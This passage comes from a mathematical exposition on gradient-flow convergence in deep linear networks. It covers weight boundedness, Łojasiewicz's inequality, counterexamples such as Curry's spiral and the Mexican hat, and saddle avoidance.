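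The matrices W_N, ..., W_2 and W_1 Q therefore follow the gradient flow of a smaller network with data Q^T X, which has full row rank. The proof bounds all of these matrices, and the rest of W_1 is constant, so the original weights are bounded too. *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity* (2023) also removes the rank assumption by reducing the problem to one where XX^T is invertible, and so proves boundedness for the squared loss with any data.

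This argument requires the unseen directions to be directions of the input. In matrix completion, the unseen directions are single entries of W, and the first layer may have no part that stays constant. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) proves that for some matrix completion problems, gradient descent on two or more layers fits the known entries while every norm of W grows towards infinity. This happens with probability at least 0.5 over the random initial weights, no matter how small those weights are.

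A 2 × 2 example shows how fitting the data can force the weights to grow. The off-diagonal entries of W have target 1, the lower right entry has target 0, and the upper left entry is free. Suppose the layers are 2 × 2 and balanced, and W starts with a positive determinant. Balanced flow preserves the rank of W at all finite times, so the determinant stays positive. If the loss tends to zero, the product of the off-diagonal entries tends to 1 and the lower right entry tends to 0, so the determinant can stay positive only if the free entry goes to infinity in absolute value.

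### Other losses and convolutional networks

The boundedness proof uses the squared loss only in its first step, which bounds W. For any proper cost, properness gives that bound, and the substitutions and the comparison of degrees stay the same. So the theorem of de Oliveira and colleagues, which assumes a square end-to-end matrix and hidden layers wider than the input, holds for every proper real-analytic cost. The boundedness argument does not need the cost to be analytic.

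Convolutional networks need a different proof. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the input. For example, a filter of four weights that moves two positions at a time turns 8 inputs into 3 outputs, so the layer's matrix has 24 entries but only four independent weights. Diederen and colleagues study such networks without activation functions. Their conservation law covers only the differences between the squared norms of the filters, so a proof cannot use it to substitute one layer's matrix for another.

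The proof for convolutional networks represents each filter as a polynomial, so the filter (w_1, w_2, w_3) becomes w_1 + w_2 x + w_3 x^2. If every filter moves one position at a time, the polynomial of the whole network is the product of the polynomials of its layers. Other step lengths only spread out the powers of x. Unlike nonzero matrices, nonzero polynomials always have a nonzero product.

If the coefficients of the product are bounded, the product can be split into linear factors with bounded coefficients. Each layer's polynomial is a constant times some of those factors, and the constants multiply to 1 or -1. This bounds the product of the squared filter norms. The differences between the squared norms are constant, so each squared norm is bounded too. For example, if a^2 b^2 is bounded and a^2 - b^2 is constant, then a^2 and b^2 are both bounded.

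The theorem covers the squared loss, higher even powers of the error, and several smooth losses that grow only linearly for large errors, such as the log-cosh loss. For these losses it assumes XX^T has full rank. The reduction to the span of the data does not carry over directly, because a change of input coordinates does not preserve the sliding structure of the first layer.

### Losses that drive the weights to infinity

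The proofs fail when the loss can fall forever as W grows. The simplest case is the loss exp(-ab), with the flow

da/dt = b exp(-ab), db/dt = a exp(-ab).

The only critical point of the loss exp(-ab) is the origin. The difference a^2 - b^2 is still constant, but the sum a + b grows in absolute value at the relative rate exp(-ab). If the weights were bounded, this rate would stay above some positive number and the sum would grow exponentially, contradicting the bound. The weights are therefore unbounded from every start except those on the line a + b = 0. They grow slowly because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. From a = b = 0.5, both weights reach 3.16 at about time 1,250 and 4.47 only at about time 12.8 million.

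The limit set of such a trajectory is empty, but the weights still converge in direction. The conservation law gives (a + b)(a - b) = c, and |a + b| goes to infinity, so a - b tends to zero and the direction of (a, b) converges to that of (1, 1) or (-1, -1).

The same is true of classification with many layers. Suppose each example has a label of 1 or -1 and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector u has a positive inner product with every example times its label. The logistic loss log(1 + e^{-z}), where z is the network's output times the label, then tends to zero as W grows in the direction of u. If instead every nonzero vector misclassifies some example, the loss grows without bound in every direction, so it is proper and the weights stay bounded.

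For separable data, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) prove in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that the loss tends to zero and the norm of every layer goes to infinity. They assume that the flow does not start at a critical point and that its initial loss is no higher than that of a network whose output is always zero. While the weights are inside any fixed ball, the norm of the gradient stays above some positive number. The integral of the squared gradient norm over time is finite, so the flow can spend only a finite time in the ball. At least one layer is therefore unbounded, and because the differences between the layers' squared norms are constant, all of them are. With the squared loss, the same conservation law keeps every layer bounded.

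The network has one output, so the last layer is a single row and has rank one. If the weights start balanced, the law forces every other layer to have rank one too. If they don't start balanced, the squared norm of a layer exceeds the square of its largest singular value by at most a constant. As the layer grows, this excess becomes negligible relative to the squared norm, and the layer divided by its norm approaches a matrix of rank one.

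For the logistic loss, the direction of W converges for almost all data to the maximum-margin direction, which is the unit vector that maximizes the smallest inner product with the examples, each multiplied by its label. The proof also requires the examples that attain this minimum to span the input space.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) extends the convergence of direction to a wide class of networks, including many with rectified-linear activations. The theorem assumes that the flow starts with the network already classifying every example correctly and with a small enough total loss. The weights divided by their norm then trace a curve of finite length, so the direction of the weights converges. The theorem excludes functions that oscillate too wildly, because the direction can spiral forever for such functions.

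Lin, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Faster Directional Convergence of Linear Neural Networks under Spherically Symmetric Data*, analyze the entire flow without assuming that the initial loss is small. They assume balanced weights and infinitely many examples whose distribution is the same in every direction. The norm of the end-to-end vector may fall at first, but after a finite time it increases toward infinity. From then on, the cosine of the angle between this vector and the correct direction approaches 1 exponentially fast.

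Nonlinear activations can make the weights diverge even when the target is a polynomial. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, study networks with smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. For a polynomial target and a large enough network and data set, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it exactly zero. Every flow that starts with a low enough loss therefore diverges. *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* (2023) notes that some sigmoid networks do have bounded trajectories.

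## From approaching a set to reaching a point

If the weights of a deep linear network stay bounded, LaSalle's principle shows that they approach the set of critical points, but not that they converge to one of them. For polynomial losses, Łojasiewicz's theorem proves that they do converge to one, by showing that they travel only a finite distance.

### Four meanings of convergence

The statement that training converges can mean any of four things, from weakest to strongest:

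1. The loss tends to some number.
2. The gradient tends to zero.
3. The distance from the weights to the set of critical points tends to zero (set convergence).
4. The weights tend to one particular critical point (pointwise convergence).

Under gradient flow the loss always converges, because it never increases and never falls below zero, but the gradient need not tend to zero. For example, a loss in one weight w can slope downhill ever more gently, except on a stretch of slope -1 and width 2^{-n} near each whole number n. The total drop can be finite, yet the weight goes to infinity and crosses infinitely many of these stretches. Even when the gradient does tend to zero, the weights need not approach the set of critical points. With the loss exp(-ab), the gradient can tend to zero while the weights move ever farther from the only critical point, the origin.

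Both examples need unbounded weights. On a bounded trajectory the first three claims all hold, and only the step to the fourth is missing.

Approaching the set of critical points is often enough for the function that the network computes to converge. Under Wendin and Altafini's assumptions on the data, the critical points have only 2^{d_y} different end-to-end matrices W. The limit set is connected, so the end-to-end matrices of its points also form a connected set, and since there are finitely many, that set contains only one matrix. W therefore converges even if the separate layers do not.

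The drift would still matter for training, because the curvature of the loss varies along a set of minima. At a global minimum of the two-weight example, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), is a^2 + b^2. It is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). The sharpness limits the step size with which gradient descent can settle at a minimum.

### A trajectory that circles forever

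In 1944 the mathematician Haskell Curry described a surface on which steepest descent never settles. Its height is zero on the unit circle and positive elsewhere, and outside the circle it has "a spiral gully making infinitely many turns about the circle". The path of descent follows the gully, so every point of the circle is a limit point of the path. Mahony, Absil and Andrews (2004) quote this example in a talk, *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, and give an explicit function of the same kind, the "Mexican hat". It also features in the paper of the same title by Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005). Here the spiral lies inside the circle. In polar coordinates,

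f(r, θ) = e^{-u} [1 - A sin(θ - u)] for r < 1, and f(r, θ) = 0 for r ≥ 1,

where u = 1/(1 - r^2) and A = 4r^4 / (4r^4 + (1 - r^2)^4).

One trajectory of the gradient flow is the curve θ = 1/(1 - r^2), that is, θ = u. To check this, write the flow in polar coordinates as dr/dt = -∂f/∂r and dθ/dt = -(1/r^2) ∂f/∂θ. On the curve the sine is 0 and its derivative, the cosine, is 1. With u' = 2r/(1 - r^2)^2 for the derivative of u, the flow there is

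dr/dt = u' e^{-u} (1 - A), dθ/dt = A e^{-u} / r^2.

Since A/(1 - A) = 4r^4/(1 - r^2)^4 = r^2 (u')^2, dividing the second equation by the first gives dθ/dr = u'. This is the slope of the curve θ = u, so a trajectory that starts on the curve stays on it.

As r tends to 1, the angle goes to infinity, so the trajectory circles forever and its limit set is the whole unit circle. The height on the curve is e^{-θ}, so each turn divides it by about 535. The speed is also close to e^{-θ}, so θ grows like log t and the speed falls like 1/t. Ten turns take roughly 10^27 units of time. The trajectory is bounded, its height and gradient tend to zero, and it approaches the set of critical points, but it does not converge to a point.

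This trajectory crosses the level curves of f at right angles, as every gradient trajectory does, so crossing at right angles does not guarantee convergence to a single point. Near the circle, the trajectory moves almost along the circle, and the level curves it crosses there are almost radial. Wendin and Altafini rely on Łojasiewicz's theorem for pointwise convergence.

The Mexican hat is infinitely differentiable but not real analytic. All its derivatives are zero on the unit circle, so its Taylor series there is zero, but f is positive just inside the circle. Mahony and colleagues remark that such counterexamples are rare and that descent methods converge to single points in practice. The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial, which equals its own Taylor series, so the loss is analytic.

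### Łojasiewicz's inequality

Let f be real analytic near a critical point p. Then there are constants c > 0 and ρ, with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, such that

||∇f(x)|| ≥ c |f(x) - f(p)|^ρ

for every x in some neighbourhood of p. The Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved this in the 1960s to describe the level sets of analytic functions. The consequence for gradient flows came about 20 years later, in a short French paper for an Italian seminar. According to Mahony and colleagues, researchers who studied evolving surfaces took it up in the early 1990s.

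The inequality limits how flat f can be at heights other than f(p). For f = x^2 the gradient has size 2|x| = 2 f^{1/2}, so ρ = 1/2. For the flatter x^4 it has size 4|x|^3 = 4 f^{3/4}, so ρ = 3/4. In the two-weight example,

||∇L|| = sqrt(2(a^2 + b^2)) L^{1/2},

which gives ρ = 1/2 near every global minimum. Depth flattens the loss near the origin. With three scalar weights, all equal to a small number s, the loss differs from its value at the origin by about s^3 and the gradient has size about 1.73 s^2, so ρ must be at least 2/3. With N scalar weights it must be at least 1 - 1/N.

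The Mexican hat function narrowly violates the inequality. On its spiral, the size of the gradient and the height are both close to e^{-θ}, so the gradient is roughly proportional to the height to the power 1, while the inequality requires a power below 1.

### Why a bounded trajectory has finite length

By Łojasiewicz's theorem, a bounded trajectory of the gradient flow of an analytic function converges to a critical point. The proof bounds the length of the trajectory.

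The trajectory x(t) is bounded, so it has a limit point p, and the invariance argument shows that p is critical. We can subtract a constant from f so that f(p) = 0. The value f(x(t)) never increases and comes arbitrarily close to f(p), so it tends to 0 from above. If it reaches 0, it stays there, so the gradient is zero from then on and the trajectory stays at p. Otherwise f stays positive along the trajectory.

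Choose a ball of radius R around p in which the inequality holds. As long as x(t) is in this ball, its speed is ||dx/dt|| = ||∇f||, and therefore

df/dt = -||∇f||^2 = -||∇f|| ||dx/dt|| ≤ -c f^ρ ||dx/dt||.

Multiply both sides by (1 - ρ) f^{-ρ}. The left side becomes the derivative of f^{1-ρ}:

d(f^{1-ρ})/dt ≤ -c(1 - ρ) ||dx/dt||.

Integrate from t_1 to t_2. The integral of the speed is the length of the path, so

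length ≤ [f(x(t_1))^{1-ρ} - f(x(t_2))^{1-ρ}] / (c(1 - ρ)) ≤ f(x(t_1))^{1-ρ} / (c(1 - ρ)).

It remains to show that the trajectory stays in the ball. Since p is a limit point and f tends to 0, there is a time t_1 at which x(t_1) is within R/2 of p and the bound on the right is below R/2. To leave the ball after t_1, the trajectory would have to travel at least R/2 inside it, which contradicts the bound. So it stays in the ball forever and its remaining length is finite. A path of finite length converges, and since p is a limit point, the trajectory converges to p.

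The integration step requires ρ < 1. If ρ were 1, the left side would be the derivative of log f, which tends to −∞ as f tends to 0, so integrating would give no bound on the length. This happens on the Mexican hat, where each turn lowers log f by 2π and adds about 2π to the length.

In the two-weight example, a^2 + b^2 is never below 0.5 along the flow from a = b = 0.5, so the inequality holds with c = 1 and ρ = 1/2. The total length of the path is therefore at most 2 sqrt(0.281), or about 1.06. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound was 5.3 at time 100 and grows with time. The actual path runs straight to (1, 1) and has length 0.71.

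### What the theorem gives for deep linear networks

The loss is a polynomial in the weights and every trajectory is bounded, so each trajectory converges to a single critical point. Chitour and colleagues and Bah and colleagues prove this for inputs X of full row rank, and it extends to all data because the weights stay bounded without that assumption. Diederen and colleagues complete their proof for linear convolutional networks in the same way, because the theorem needs only boundedness and the Łojasiewicz inequality. De Oliveira and colleagues assume analyticity in their result for proper costs, and they use that assumption at this step.

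The theorem also covers trajectories that don't follow the negative gradient exactly. Mahony and colleagues require only that the angle between the direction of motion and the negative gradient stay below 90 degrees by a fixed margin, and that the trajectory stop when the loss stops falling. The trajectory then either converges or goes to infinity. For example, the change of variables that reduces the data to singular values only multiplies the first layer's gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix. This satisfies the angle condition, so the flow converges in both the original and the new weights.

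The inequality also gives a rate of convergence. Let g be the loss minus its limit. Near the limit, dg/dt ≤ -c^2 g^{2ρ}. If ρ = 1/2, g falls at least as fast as a multiple of e^{-c^2 t}. If ρ is larger, g is at most a constant times t^{-1/(2ρ-1)}. Three scalar weights that all start at the same negative value are an example of the slower case. Each weight shrinks to zero like 1/t, and g shrinks like t^{-3}, which matches ρ = 2/3. For a general network, the theorem does not give ρ, c or the size of the neighbourhood, so it does not predict how long training takes. It also does not establish whether the limit is a global minimum.

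Analyticity even controls the direction of approach. René Thom conjectured in 1989 that a convergent gradient trajectory of an analytic function does not spiral around its limit, and Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved this about ten years later. In *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, Gruen (2024) shows that smoothness is not enough here either by constructing a smooth function with a trajectory that converges to the origin along r = 1/s, θ = log log s, as the parameter s goes to infinity. The trajectory has finite length but turns around the origin infinitely often. It turns so slowly that the first full turn from r = 1/2 ends at a radius of about 10^{-161}.

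### When LaSalle's principle is enough

For two weights, Łojasiewicz's theorem is unnecessary. The flow conserves a^2 - b^2 = c, and the limit set must satisfy the same equation. On the curve ab = 1, substituting b = 1/a gives a^4 - c a^2 - 1 = 0, so

a^2 = (c + sqrt(c^2 + 4)) / 2.

This leaves two candidate limit points, (a, 1/a) and its negative, plus the origin if c = 0. The limit set is connected, and a connected subset of a finite set is a single point, so the trajectory converges to one of these candidates.

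The conservation law also locates the end point. For the starting point (2, 0), c = 4. At the end point a^2 = 2 + sqrt(5), so the candidates are (2.058, 0.486) and (-2.058, -0.486). Throughout training, a^2 = 4 + b^2 is at least 4, so a cannot change sign and the weights converge to (2.058, 0.486).

The argument fails for matrices, as a count of dimensions shows. Take two d × d layers and an invertible Σ. The global minima are the solutions of W_2 W_1 = Σ. One can choose any invertible W_1 and set W_2 = Σ W_1^{-1}, so the minima form a surface of dimension d^2. The conserved matrix W_1 W_1^T - W_2^T W_2 is symmetric and has d(d+1)/2 independent entries. Fixing them leaves

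d^2 - d(d+1)/2 = d(d-1)/2

dimensions. The count is exact, because the d(d+1)/2 conditions are independent at every global minimum. If they were not, some nonzero symmetric matrix Z would satisfy SZ + ZT = 0 with S = W_1 W_1^T and T = W_2^T W_2. Both S and T are positive definite, and then the only solution is Z = 0.

In the two-weight case, d = 1, no free dimensions remain. One remains for d = 2, and 4,950 remain for d = 100. Free dimensions can also remain in deeper networks. In the network with 198 weights, the set of global minima has dimension 154. The four hidden layers of width 6 give at most 84 conserved quantities, so at least 70 dimensions remain free.

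With d = 2, balanced weights and Σ = diag(2, 1), the remaining dimension is a closed loop of points W_1 = Q Σ^{1/2}, W_2 = Σ^{1/2} Q^T, where Q is any rotation. All of them have zero loss and zero imbalance. LaSalle's principle and the conservation law don't rule out a trajectory that circles this loop forever, as one does on the Mexican hat. Symmetry doesn't single out a point either. Wendin and Altafini show that multiplying the starting weights by a rotation of the hidden layer multiplies the entire trajectory by the same rotation, so if a trajectory from outside the loop converges to one of its points, other trajectories converge to each of the others. Only the finite length of the path proves that each trajectory converges to a single point of the loop.

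### Morse-Bott conditions

Pointwise convergence can also follow from the shape of the loss near its minima, without analyticity. A function satisfies the Morse-Bott condition at a local minimum if the nearby minima of equal height form a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive in every direction perpendicular to it. The valley then has a smooth floor and walls that rise quadratically. Rebjock and Boumal (2024) prove in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* that, for functions with continuous second derivatives, this is essentially equivalent to the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

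f(x) - f(p) ≤ ||∇f(x)||^2 / (2μ)

near p, for some μ > 0. This is Łojasiewicz's inequality with ρ = 1/2, so the path-length proof applies unchanged and the loss converges exponentially.

Rebjock and Boumal also show that a function of the form g(φ(x)) satisfies the Morse-Bott condition at a minimum if the derivative of φ has constant rank nearby and the Hessian of g is positive definite there. For a deep linear network, φ multiplies the layers and g(W) is ||Σ - W||^2 / 2, whose Hessian is the identity. Suppose that Σ has rank d_y and no hidden layer is narrower than the output. At a global minimum, W_N ... W_1 = Σ, so the product W_N ... W_2 also has rank d_y, and changing W_1 alone can produce any small change in the end-to-end matrix. The derivative of φ therefore has full rank near every global minimum, so the Morse-Bott condition holds at each one.

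The minima may not form a smooth manifold when the target loses rank. With target 0, the two-weight loss is (ab)^2 / 2, and its minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Starting from a = b, the flow follows da/dt = -a^3, so the weights shrink only like 1/sqrt(2t). Łojasiewicz's inequality still holds at the origin, with ρ = 3/4, so the flow still converges to a single point.

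The Morse-Bott condition also describes only local minima, so it does not cover a trajectory that converges to a saddle. Mahony and colleagues object that conditions on the Hessian require detailed knowledge of the critical set in advance, whereas a polynomial is clearly analytic from its formula. For deep linear networks, analyticity proves that a limit exists for every starting point, and the Morse-Bott condition adds an exponential rate if the limit is a global minimum with an end-to-end matrix of full rank.

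### Which equilibria are stable

The path-length bound also implies that local minima are stable. Absil and Kurdyka (2006) prove in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* that if f is analytic, an equilibrium of its gradient flow is stable exactly when it is a local minimum.

For smooth functions, neither direction holds. One of their counterexamples is

f(x, y) = e^{-1/y^2} (y^2 + 1 + sin(1/y^2)) / (1 + x^2),

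with f = 0 where y = 0. The origin is a global minimum. In the y direction, however, there are infinitely many little valleys and ridges that crowd together near y = 0. A trajectory that starts close to the origin with x and y positive cannot cross the nearest critical height of y below it, so y stays above a positive number. Meanwhile x slides down the slope 1/(1 + x^2) to infinity, so the origin is unstable. The function e^{-1/x^2} sin(1/x) shows the opposite failure. It takes negative values arbitrarily close to 0, so 0 is not a local minimum, but its local minima on both sides of 0 fence trajectories in and make 0 stable.

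Suppose that f is analytic and p is a local minimum with f(p) = 0. While a trajectory that starts at x_0 stays near p, its length is at most f(x_0)^{1-ρ} / (c(1 - ρ)). This bound tends to zero as x_0 approaches p, so a trajectory that starts close enough to p stays near p. Now suppose that p is not a local minimum. Then there are points arbitrarily close to p where f is less than f(p). By Łojasiewicz's inequality, f equals f(p) at every critical point near p. If a trajectory from one of the lower points stayed in a small ball around p, it would approach the critical points there, and f would tend to f(p) along it. This is impossible because f starts below f(p) and never increases along the trajectory. So the trajectory leaves the ball, and p is unstable.

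Every global minimum of a deep linear network is therefore stable, which does not follow from the falling loss alone. For example, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) raises the loss to 0.005. By the bound, the path from there can be at most about 0.071 long. The flow moves the weights 0.069, to (1.054, 0.949), which is 0.074 from (1, 1), and they do not return. Critical points that are not local minima are unstable because some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to them leave, though this does not show that most do.

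### Losses that are not analytic

Networks with smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent have analytic losses when the loss on each example is analytic. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) applies Łojasiewicz's inequality to such networks with one hidden layer. It proves that if some weights fit the data exactly, a flow that starts close enough to the set of such weights converges to a point in the set. Its path is no longer than a constant times a power of the initial distance to the set.

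Rectified-linear activations have a kink at zero, so the losses of networks that use them are not analytic. Kurdyka (1998) extended the inequality to a wider class that includes many non-analytic functions in *On gradients of functions definable in o-minimal structures*. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets and functions that excludes infinite oscillation, because every definable subset of the line must consist of finitely many points and intervals. Functions built from finitely many polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and case distinctions are definable. The Mexican hat is not definable because its sine goes through infinitely many periods as r tends to 1.

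Kurdyka's inequality replaces the power by a general increasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0. Near a critical point at height zero, wherever f is positive,

||∇(ψ(f(x)))|| ≥ 1.

Choosing ψ(s) = s^{1-ρ} / (c(1 - ρ)) recovers Łojasiewicz's inequality. The proof of the length bound becomes shorter. Along the flow, ψ(f) falls at least as fast as the path lengthens, so the remaining length is at most the current value of ψ(f). Within a bounded region, a single constant bounds the lengths of all trajectories.

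The squared loss of a network with rectified-linear activations is piecewise polynomial in the weights, and therefore definable. The gradient does not exist at the kinks, so the flow uses generalized gradients, which combine the gradients from the neighbouring pieces. *The complexity of first-order optimization methods from a metric perspective* (2023) gives a new proof of Kurdyka's inequality for such nonsmooth definable functions. Each bounded trajectory therefore converges to a single point, which is critical in the generalized sense. Boundedness is harder to prove than for linear networks, because the conservation law is weaker.

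## Which critical points the flow reaches

Under gradient flow the weights of a deep linear network always converge to a single critical point, but that point can be a saddle where the loss is still high. With two weight matrices, almost every start leads to a global minimum. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so random initial weights avoid them with probability one. With three or more matrices the known theorems are weaker, because some saddles are too flat for the standard argument.

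### The critical points and their losses

Take the reduced form of the loss, with target Σ, and suppose for simplicity that Σ is square with distinct positive singular values. At a critical point the gradient of the first layer is zero, so (W_N ... W_2)^T (Σ - W) = 0. Multiplying on the left by W_1^T gives

W^T Σ = W^T W.

The gradient of the last layer gives ΣW^T = WW^T in the same way. Both right-hand sides are symmetric, so W^T Σ = ΣW and ΣW^T = WΣ. Therefore

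Σ^2 W = ΣW^T Σ = WΣ^2.

A matrix that commutes with a diagonal matrix with distinct entries is itself diagonal, so W is diagonal. The equation W^T Σ = W^T W then gives w_i σ_i = w_i^2 for each diagonal entry w_i, so w_i is either 0 or σ_i. At every critical point, the end-to-end matrix keeps some singular values of the target and drops the rest, and the loss is half the sum of the squares of the dropped ones. Chitour and colleagues prove this for rectangular targets as well.

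For Σ = diag(3, 1), W has four possible values at a critical point. Keeping both singular values gives loss 0. Dropping the 1 gives diag(3, 0) and loss 0.5, dropping the 3 gives diag(0, 1) and loss 4.5, and dropping both gives loss 5. If the narrowest hidden layer has only one node, W has rank at most one, and diag(3, 0) gives the lowest loss the network can reach.

Wendin and Altafini compare critical points by moving W in a straight line from one to another. If the end keeps everything the start keeps, and more, the loss falls all the way. For example, it falls from 5 to 0.5 between 0 and diag(3, 0). But from diag(0, 1) to diag(3, 0), it falls from 4.5 to 0.45 nine tenths of the way along, then rises to 0.5. These lines are not trajectories of the flow, because a trajectory that starts at a critical point stays there.

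When no hidden layer is narrower than the output, only the critical points with loss 0 are local minima, and all others are saddles. The flow therefore cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum, but it could still converge to a saddle. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved for certain two-layer networks that every local minimum is global, and conjectured the same for deeper ones. Kenji Kawaguchi proved the deep case in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016).

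### Strict and non-strict saddles

A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. The two-weight loss is

(1 - ab)^2 / 2 = 1/2 - ab + a^2 b^2 / 2.

The term -ab gives the Hessian at the origin the eigenvalues 1 and -1, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three scalar weights the loss is

(1 - abc)^2 / 2 = 1/2 - abc + a^2 b^2 c^2 / 2,

which has no terms of degree two, so the Hessian at the origin is zero. The origin is still a saddle, because along a = b = c = t the loss falls when t is slightly positive and rises when t is slightly negative. But it is a non-strict saddle.

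Bah and colleagues show that the same happens for matrices. Set each layer to t V_j and let Z = V_N ... V_1. The loss is then

||Σ||^2 / 2 - t^N tr(Σ^T Z) + t^{2N} ||Z||^2 / 2.

Some choice of the V_j makes the trace positive, so the loss falls by an amount of order t^N as t grows from zero. This decrease appears in the Hessian only if N = 2.

Some saddles of deeper networks are less flat. With three scalar weights, the point (0, 1, 0) is also critical. The middle weight is close to 1 near this point, so the loss is about 1/2 - ac, as in the two-weight case, and the saddle is strict.

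For matrices, strictness depends partly on which singular values W keeps. If W drops a singular value larger than one it keeps, the saddle is strict at any depth. For example, suppose Σ = diag(3, 1) and W = diag(0, 1). Let R be the rotation by an angle φ, and replace the last layer by R W_N and the first by W_1 R^T. The end-to-end matrix becomes R W R^T, which has the same Frobenius norm as W but is partly aligned with the direction of the larger singular value. The loss is then 4.5 - 2 sin^2 φ, which has a negative second derivative at φ = 0.

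If W keeps the r largest singular values, rotation does not lower the loss, and strictness depends on the individual layers. Wendin and Altafini report that the saddle is non-strict if at least three layers have rank exactly r. For example, two networks with three 2 × 2 layers can both have W = diag(3, 0), and therefore the same loss, but differ in strictness. If each layer is diag(∛3, 0), all three layers must change to produce the missing second entry, so the saddle is non-strict. If the layers are diag(3, 0), the identity and diag(1, 0), changing the first and last is enough, so the saddle is strict.

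### Why almost every start avoids a strict saddle

To show that most trajectories that start near a saddle leave it, one needs to know how large the set of starts that converge to it is. In the two-weight example, the sum and difference of the weights obey

d(a + b)/dt = (1 - ab)(a + b), d(a - b)/dt = -(1 - ab)(a - b).

Near the origin, 1 - ab is close to 1, so the difference a - b shrinks like e^{-t} and the sum a + b grows like e^t. A trajectory therefore converges to the origin if and only if it starts on the line b = -a, where the sum is exactly zero. A random start lies on this line with probability zero.

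The general argument also uses the Hessian H at the saddle. A small deviation δ from the saddle follows dδ/dt = -Hδ plus smaller terms, so it grows exponentially along any direction in which H has a negative eigenvalue. By the center-stable manifold theorem, the trajectories that stay near the saddle forever lie on a surface whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues that are not negative. At a strict saddle, at least one eigenvalue is negative, so the surface has a lower dimension than the whole space and therefore zero volume. Running the flow backwards from this surface for 1, 2, 3 and so on units of time gives the distant starting points that end up on it. The backward flow is smooth, so each of these sets has zero volume, and so does their countable union.

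This argument is incomplete because deep linear networks have continuous families of saddles, and a union of uncountably many sets of zero volume can fill the space, just as line segments fill a square. Liao, Chitour and Couillet raised this objection to earlier local analyses in *Almost Global Convergence to Global Minima for Gradient Descent*. The argument can be completed because each strict saddle has a neighbourhood in which one surface contains the trajectories that converge to it or to nearby saddles, and countably many such neighbourhoods cover all the strict saddles. Bah and colleagues extended an existing theorem about gradient descent to gradient flow, showing that the flow avoids all the strict saddles from almost every starting point.

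For two 2 × 2 layers and Σ = diag(3, 1), the weight space has eight dimensions, and one can compute the dimension of the set of initial weights that lead to each critical value.

| End-to-end matrix | Loss | Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian | Dimension of the set of starts that end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | 2 | 6 |
| diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| diag(3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

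The starts in the first row are those with W_2 = -W_1^T, a four-dimensional set that generalizes the line b = -a. Only the set of starts in the last row has positive volume.

### Two layers

With two layers, every saddle is strict. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the output, there is a short proof that works for any smooth cost f(W). Let G be the gradient of f at W = W_2 W_1. For the squared loss, G = W - Σ. At a critical point of the network, W_2^T G = 0 and G W_1^T = 0. Suppose that G is not zero. Then the rank of W_2 is smaller than the number of outputs, so there is a unit vector h with W_2 h = 0. Choose unit vectors u and v such that u^T G v = g > 0, and replace

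W_1 by W_1 + t h v^T, and W_2 by W_2 - tε u h^T.

The product becomes

W - tε u h^T W_1 - t^2 ε u v^T.

The last term lowers the cost by about t^2 ε g. The middle term has no first-order effect on the cost, because G W_1^T = 0, and its second-order effect is at most a constant times t^2 ε^2. If ε is small enough, the cost falls in proportion to t^2, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

Chitour and colleagues conjectured that for almost every data set, and for any number of layers, gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every initialization. They call this the overfitting conjecture because the global minimum is the least-squares solution, which can fit the training data closely but predict new data poorly. The conjecture assumes that X and Y have full row rank, that the output is no wider than the input or any hidden layer, and that the singular values of the target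 are distinct.

They proved it for one hidden layer, assuming also that no two critical points with different end-to-end matrices have the same loss. Then the critical points with a given loss form a smooth surface, and the Hessian is zero only in directions along the surface. In every other direction the flow either approaches the surface or leaves it exponentially fast. A trajectory that comes close therefore leaves and drops below that critical value, unless it started in a set of zero volume. It cannot return, because the loss never increases. There are only finitely many critical values, so after finitely many such drops only the global minimum remains.

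Bah and colleagues proved the two-layer result assuming only that the inputs X have full row rank. Their theorem allows hidden layers narrower than the output, repeated singular values and targets of lower rank. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extends the result to gradient descent with finite step sizes.

De Oliveira and colleagues extend this result to proper, real-analytic costs f. In addition to the assumptions of their convergence theorem, they assume that every critical point of f has full rank. From almost every initialization, the two-layer flow then converges to weights whose product is a critical point of f. Factoring W into two layers adds saddles, but almost no trajectory converges to them. The theorem does not guarantee a global minimum, because f itself may have critical points that are not global minima.

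For one input, one output and k hidden nodes, they also find the exceptional set exactly. If f decreases at zero, this set lies within the starting points where the two weight vectors satisfy w_1 = -w_2^T, and if f increases at zero, the condition is w_1 = w_2^T. No other property of the cost affects this condition.

### Balanced starts

Bah and colleagues point out that balanced weights, for which every imbalance matrix is zero, have zero volume in the space of all weights, so a theorem about almost every starting point need not hold for them.

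Many of them do lead to saddles. Take square layers, Σ = diag(3, 1), and a balanced start at which W has a negative determinant. Balanced flow preserves the rank of W, so the determinant stays negative. The determinant of Σ is 3, so W cannot converge to Σ, and the weights must converge to a saddle. In the two-weight case, the balanced starts with a negative product are the points on the line b = -a other than the origin. For two layers, this does not conflict with the theorem, because an arbitrarily small imbalance is enough to let almost every such start escape.

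For balanced networks of any depth, Bah and colleagues prove that the flow from almost every starting W of rank k converges either to the best matrix of rank k or to a critical point of lower rank. They conjecture that the rank drops only for a set of starting matrices with zero volume. The determinant argument shows that this conjecture is false when the starting W is square and invertible, but the argument does not apply to smaller k.

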